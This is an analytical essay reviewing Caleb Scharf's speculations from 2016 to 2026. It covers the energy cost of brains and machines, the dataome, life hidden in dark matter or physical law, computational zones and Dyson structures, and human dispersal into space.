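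A machine may also not have to be efficient at all. Aeon's *Now it's time to prepare for the Machinocene* (2016) listed the brain's 20 watts among the biological constraints that machines would escape. An artificial mind can draw on a power station instead of depending on food as a brain does. This reverses Scharf's reading of the same number and is the better reading wherever power is plentiful.

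Scharf's concern about the total energy bill has held up better than his figure for one mind. In a commentary for Physics Today (2022), he accepted that computing was becoming more efficient, but argued that the tasks people give computers were growing exponentially, citing a study that found world computing capacity rising by about 60% a year. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, energy use still grows by about 14% a year and doubles roughly every five years. Efficiency gains of 55% a year, the older trend that Sandberg used, would have almost offset the growth in capacity. For AI, demand is clearly growing faster than efficiency: Epoch AI reports that the power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

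The commentary also covered resources that a chip's power rating leaves out. A 2002 study had found that making one 2-gram memory chip took 1.7 kilograms of fuel and chemicals and 32 kilograms of water. Scharf doubted that quantum computers would help much, because a D-Wave machine of 2015 drew about 25 kilowatts, largely for refrigeration. He worried that the information people create and store outside their bodies, which he calls the dataome, might become more of a burden than a benefit.

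Scharf repeated a projection that computing would need more energy by 2040 than the world then produced. So far, that looks too high. AI's power use would have to double about every year and a half until 2040 to grow from 30 gigawatts to the roughly 20 terawatts that humanity consumes. It has recently grown at about that pace, but utilities and investors would have to sustain that growth for another 14 years.

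### What living hardware could offer

The brain still has a large energy advantage over machines built to imitate it. It stores memories in the same synapses that do the computing, so it doesn't have to fetch them from a separate chip. Engineers have tried to copy this with neuromorphic chips, which imitate the way neurons work. Steve Furber, a computer engineer at Manchester, designed a neuromorphic machine called SpiNNaker with a million ARM processors, the type found in phones. He built it partly to understand how the brain runs on so little power. In the University of Manchester's *The man who is building a brain*, he says a more ambitious machine "would need a small power station just to keep it going".

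The neuroscientist Anil Seth offers an explanation for the brain's energy efficiency that would support Scharf's argument. Ordinary computers keep software strictly separate from hardware so that the same program can run on any machine. In a passage that *Only what is alive can be conscious* quotes, Seth argues that maintaining this separation is "energetically expensive" and that evolution had no reason to do it. In a brain, the activity of the cells may be inseparable from their physical makeup. A machine designed on the same principle would save energy, but nobody could copy its mind to another machine as easily as a file. It would lose one of the main attractions of postbiological life, along with easy backups and repair.

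The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that brain-like hardware may eventually have to merge with synthetic biology. This is the closest anyone comes to giving Scharf's machines a technical reason to use living cells. The argument works only if the brain's efficiency comes from the chemistry of its cells rather than their arrangement, which chips that combine memory and computing could copy.

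A few companies already compute with living neurons, on a very small scale. In 2022 researchers at Cortical Labs in Australia reported that about 800,000 neurons growing on a chip had learned to play a simple version of the video game Pong. A human brain has over 100,000 times as many neurons. In 2025 the company began selling a computer that contains human neurons. The cells need warmth, nutrients and waste removal, and the equipment that provides these also uses power. Similarly, a human brain runs on 20 watts only because a body keeps it alive, and the two together use about 100 watts at rest.

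## November 2016 to 2026: Scharf's later work on life, machines and nature

In November 2016, eight months after the Aeon essay, Scharf offered another explanation of where advanced minds might have gone. In a Nautilus essay, *Is Physical Law an Alien Intelligence?*, he suggested that some of what astronomers study as nature could be alive. Both essays start from the Fermi paradox and the idea that we might fail to recognize aliens. In Aeon, Scharf suggests that machine minds may return to biology because they need so much energy, whereas in Nautilus he imagines civilizations that leave ordinary matter altogether or blend into it so completely that they look like physics.

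### Life that looks like physics

Scharf begins with Arthur C. Clarke's remark that any sufficiently advanced technology looks like magic, which he finds too modest. Stone Age farmers who met a visitor with an iPhone would still recognize a fellow human, but a much older civilization might have changed its substrate, the material its minds run on. Scharf supposes that life can use any building blocks that allow enough complexity, and that machines will one day decode living things down to their atoms. A civilization could then copy itself and its whole world into something else.

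His first candidate is dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity helps hold galaxies together. It makes up about 27% of the universe's mass and energy, compared with 5% for ordinary matter. Cosmologists usually assume that its particles barely interact and so form featureless clouds. But some astronomers have suggested that part of it interacts through long-range forces of its own, perhaps including its own kind of light. It might then be complex enough to live in, and it would be safe, because the radiation from supernovas and gamma-ray bursts passes through it. A civilization would need only a way to transfer itself, which Scharf calls "a dark-matter 3D printer".

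He also wonders whether life could have sped up the expansion of the universe. The expansion began to accelerate about five billion years ago, when the earliest life could already have been evolving for eight billion years. Living things take in concentrated energy and give off waste heat. This is easier in cold surroundings, and a universe that expands faster also cools faster. Scharf admits that the plan would backfire over hundreds of billions of years, because matter would become too thinly spread to supply fresh energy. The benefit would also come slowly, since the temperature of the background radiation takes about 11 billion years to halve at the present rate.

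That radiation, left over from the early universe, could serve as a backup. Every cubic centimeter of space contains about 400 of its photons, so data spread across them would survive any local disaster. Quantum entanglement between the photons might help correct errors. Scharf does not say how anyone would get the data back. A photon travels at the speed of light, so its sender can never catch up with it, and only someone in its path can read it.

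The last speculation comes from Carl Sagan's novel *Contact* (1985). Its heroine computes a transcendental number (π is one) to 10^20 places and finds an artificial message there. Scharf suggests that advanced life may be part of physical law, down to the behavior of particles and fields.

### Whether anyone could tell

Scharf concedes that these ideas might seem impossible to test, since the aliens in them look exactly like nature. The dark-matter version is the easiest to rule out, because it requires dark matter to have a rich set of interactions, and physicists may find that it has none. If they do find some, the idea remains possible but unconfirmed, since dark matter could have these interactions without anything living in it.

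Scharf goes further and asks whether living things might be moving the stars themselves, with no dark matter involved. He doubts this is any less plausible than a failure of the known laws of physics. The idea seems much less plausible, because it requires aliens as well as new physics, since the aliens would still need some unknown force to move the stars.

Cosmic acceleration has a simpler explanation too. Matter thins out as the universe grows, while dark energy, in the standard model, keeps the same density and so eventually dominates. This doesn't explain why the change happened so close to our own era. Some cosmologists answer that there are many universes, and that we must live in one that suits life. But astronomers can measure the history of the expansion, and it should show a sudden change if someone switched the acceleration on.

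The photon archive is much harder to check. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Caleb Scharf on The Ascent of Information*, podcast host Michael Garfield brought up a 1999 result by Michael Lachmann, Mark Newman and Cristopher Moore. They showed that an optimally encoded radio or light signal might be indistinguishable from blackbody radiation, the smooth glow of a warm object. The cosmic background has this kind of spectrum, so we can't use it to tell whether the background is a perfect archive or plain heat.

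Sagan's scene describes a test, but a convincing message would have to be much longer than 20 digits, because 10^20 random digits should contain any chosen 20-digit message about once by chance. The idea that physical laws are alive can be tested only if the laws sometimes vary, because a living law that never changed would make the same predictions as a lifeless one.

None of this would embarrass Scharf, who presents his candidates as things seen "through the warped bottom of a beer glass" and writes "Beats me" about how a civilization might have altered the expansion.

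A similar speculation, the stellivore hypothesis, is that some dense stars drawing gas from a companion are living things that feed on it. *Power Density as a Universal Biosignature* (Cowing, 2026) describes an attempt to study this idea through power density, the power something uses relative to its mass, which astronomers can measure. A resting human uses about 7,000 times as much power per kilogram as the Sun gives out, so the measure separates some living things from some lifeless ones. But a candle flame also has a high power density, and gas falling onto a dense star releases a great deal of power without life.

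### Quantum machines and the dataome

Scharf next argued, in *Do Quantum Machines Roam the Universe?* (2018), a blog post for Scientific American, that alien machines are more likely to use qubits than bits. A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit and can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Scharf, who said he had recently raised his grasp of the subject to "poor-to-middling", was surprised by how natural quantum computing is. It uses properties that all matter and light have, such as spin and polarization. Any species that learns physics should come across it, whereas building logic out of vacuum tubes or treated silicon could be a peculiar detour.

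This is a good reason to expect aliens to discover quantum computing, but a weaker one to expect them to rely on it, because quantum computers have a large advantage only on certain kinds of problem and their qubits need careful protection from their surroundings.

The energy needed to sustain information is central to *The Selfish Dataome* (2018), the Nautilus article in which Scharf introduced the dataome, our store of information outside our bodies. The title refers to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, which treats bodies as temporary carriers of genes. Scharf's main example is Shakespeare. He estimates that people have produced two to four billion copies of the plays and other writings, and that lifting them has taken over four trillion joules. For three billion copies, that is about 1,300 joules each, or several hundred lifts at a few joules per lift, which seems high for books that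 spend most of their time on shelves. His figures for paper are more solid. In the United States in 2006, making a page took roughly its own weight in coal.

Scharf asks whether we keep all this data because it benefits us, or because the data that survives is whatever gets people to copy it. Humans may have become a "supporting organelle" for their dataome. He compares this to the relationship between people and their gut microbes, where each side both benefits and burdens the other. The burden can grow out of control, and he suggests that the rapid growth of nearly worthless data may be something like a cancer.

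He took the idea further in his book *The Ascent of Information* (2021). In an interview with Glasberg (2021), *The Information We Create Has a Life of Its Own*, he included libraries and machines in the dataome and called it "an alternate living system" in symbiosis with us. In *My 3 Greatest Revelations*, he described it as an alien world "right under our nose".

Viruses depend on their hosts, so the dataome's dependence on people is a weak objection to calling it alive. A stronger one is that evolution by natural selection needs a population whose members vary and reproduce. Books, songs and programs form such populations, but Earth has only one dataome, and it has no offspring. So it is easier to accept that pieces of data evolve than that all of them together make up one living thing.

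The dataome uses energy whether or not it is alive. On the Santa Fe podcast, Scharf said that it already used about as much energy as the bodies of 700 million people. At 100 watts each, that is 70 gigawatts. By Epoch AI's estimate, the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would add the equivalent of another 300 million people, if counted separately from Scharf's figure.

The important change for the question in the Aeon essay is that biology and machines now evolve together, each affecting the other's evolution, instead of taking turns. In Scientific American's *The Origin of Technosignatures*, Scharf wrote that the lesson for astronomers is that technosignatures, the observable traces of technology beyond Earth, come from dataomes as biosignatures such as oxygen come from genomes. The rising carbon content of our atmosphere is partly a by-product of our dataome, and it harms the conditions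 our bodies need. He also allowed that a dataome might outlast the living things it evolved with.

Paul Gilster discussed the idea in Centauri Dreams' *Technosignatures* (2021) and had trouble seeing what it adds to existing searches, since astronomers already look for industrial pollution and large structures without it. To be useful, the theory would have to predict which traces appear together, or in what order, and Scharf had not yet developed it to that point.

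### Computational zones

Scharf's next attempt came with numbers. The habitable zone is the range of distances from a star at which a planet could have liquid water. Scharf and Witkowski (2023), in *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones*, replace it with something more general. A computational zone is any environment where matter and energy allow computation, whether in cells, chips or something stranger. Three things limit it:

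- **Capacity** is the number of physical states that can hold information, such as the letters in all the DNA on a planet, and how quickly they can change.
- **Energy** is the power available to change them, subject to the Landauer limit.
- **Substrate** is what does the computing. Silicon melts at about 1,410 °C, but a mechanical computer made of tungsten could work up to 3,422 °C.

Earth's DNA could perform far more computation than the available energy allows. If cells were reading all of it at once, they would perform up to 10^39 operations a second. At about 10^-19 joules each, that would take 10^20 watts, a thousand times the sunlight that Earth's surface absorbs. So nearly all of the planet's DNA must be idle at any moment. Scharf and Witkowski put the real rate below 10^30 to 10^32 operations a second.

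They also give figures that support the Aeon essay. A cell spends about 3.2 × 10^-19 joules to add one amino acid to a protein, some 26 times the theoretical minimum for that step. An average computer uses millions of times the Landauer limit. Building proteins shows that living chemistry can handle information using very little energy, although it is not thinking.

Their most ambitious example is a Dyson structure that uses its star's light to compute. The largest share of the light's energy that can do useful work is

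ε = 1 − (4/3)(T₀/T) + (1/3)(T₀/T)^4

where T is the temperature of the star's surface and T₀ that of the structure. For a star like the Sun at 5,800 K and a structure at 290 K, about room temperature, T₀/T is 0.05 and ε is 93%. The Sun gives out 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and erasing a bit at 290 K costs at least 2.8 × 10^-21 joules, so the structure could erase at most

0.93 × 3.8 × 10^26 ÷ (2.8 × 10^-21) ≈ 1.3 × 10^47 bits per second

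This quantifies the objection that machines with a star to themselves don't need to save energy. Even at the Aeon essay's figure of 19 gigawatts per mind, the same power would run about 19 quadrillion minds, or 2.6 million for every person alive in 2016.

Colder structures do more computing per joule because the Landauer limit falls with temperature. They can also run on the waste heat of warmer ones, and engineers have imagined nesting shells like Russian dolls to use this heat. Scharf and Witkowski also suggest brown dwarfs, which are too small to shine as ordinary stars do. The table applies their formulas to three cases, with distances in multiples of the Earth-Sun distance.

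| Structure | Distance from its star | Wavelength of strongest glow | Maximum bits erased per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the Sun, at 290 K | 1.9 | 10 micrometers | 1.3 × 10^47 |
| Around the Sun, at 50 K | 63 | 58 micrometers | 8 × 10^47 |
| Around a cool brown dwarf, at 53 K | 0.1 | 55 micrometers | 2 × 10^42 |

Cooling the structure around the Sun from 290 K to 50 K allows about six times as much computing, but requires collectors with more than 1,000 times the area. Scharf and Witkowski cite work by Jason Wright that found nested shells have little or no advantage in some circumstances. The brown dwarf supplies far less power, but the structure around it is small and could still do at least 10^19 times as much computing as all of Earth's present technology.

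Searching for the cold structures would be far more practical than checking whether dark matter is inhabited. They would appear as points of far-infrared light, mostly at 50 to 100 micrometers, with nothing visible at the same spot. Earlier searches for Dyson structures generally looked at shorter wavelengths, but the data for a new search already exist. The Japanese satellite AKARI cataloged about 430,000 infrared sources, and the older IRAS catalogs still contain several dozen unidentified ones. A search would produce only candidates for closer study, because distant dusty galaxies also glow in the far infrared and IRAS images are too blurred to match many sources with known objects.

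Near the end, Scharf and Witkowski add a "highly speculative" suggestion that technological species may learn that biological computation works in too few places, and that physical law may then push them toward other ways of existing. In the acknowledgements they hope to "get away with publishing the penultimate paragraph". The Aeon essay describes a move in the opposite direction, from machines back to biology, but the two ideas are compatible. Cells may be very efficient where they can live, and machines may still be better because they can work almost anywhere else.

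### *The Giant Leap*

*The Giant Leap* (2025), Scharf's book on space exploration, treats leaving Earth as an evolutionary change on the scale of life's move from sea to land. He calls life's spread through the solar system the Dispersal. Isolation should split species there, as it did on the Galápagos, and gene editing could speed this up. The inhabitants may therefore no longer be modern humans. In Scientific American's *Is Space the Place for Earth's Next Evolutionary Leap?*, he preferred artificial habitats to planets because builders can shield a habitat from radiation and spin it to imitate Earth's gravity.

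Scharf treats machines as part of life. An excerpt in Nautilus describes robots as life's "extended augmentations" and Saturn's moon Titan as a place "solely for machines". Scharf told TIME that technology is an adaptive trait, like the nests of termites and birds. In a conversation with Adam Frank, an astrophysicist who has worked with him, he imagined trillions of "humans, machines, hybrids" in thousands of habitats and listed both DNA and silicon chips as tools of evolution.

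In 2016, Scharf gave the brain's low power use as the reason machines might want to become biological, but *Space Exploration Speaks to the Core of Who We Are* (2026) treats biology's low power as an obstacle that kept life on the ground until a species learned to build rockets. A 70-kilogram person moving at 8 kilometers per second, roughly orbital speed, has 2.2 billion joules of kinetic energy. A resting body takes more than eight months to use that much energy, and a rocket has to deliver it in about ten minutes.

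Scharf has not become convinced that machines will take over. When he wondered to Jaime Green whether biological intelligence is fleeting, he called the idea "quite a leap", whereas Shostak, in the same excerpt in The Daily Beast, takes a machine future for granted. The return to biology does not appear in the 2023 paper or in Scharf's interviews about *The Giant Leap*.

In *Caleb Scharf: Five Way Interview* (2026), the interviewer asked Scharf whether AI, rather than space, might be life's next frontier. He answered that it could be both, and that AI could help life overcome its biological limits by becoming "our space-worthy avatars". An avatar acts for someone else, so the minds in charge may well stay biological in this scenario while the machines do the traveling.

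That arrangement doesn't fit easily with what he told TIME about the Fermi paradox. He said trips to other stars take so long that they may be a barrier for all biological life, and perhaps we feel alone because no one gets past it. But a civilization with good avatars could send them instead.
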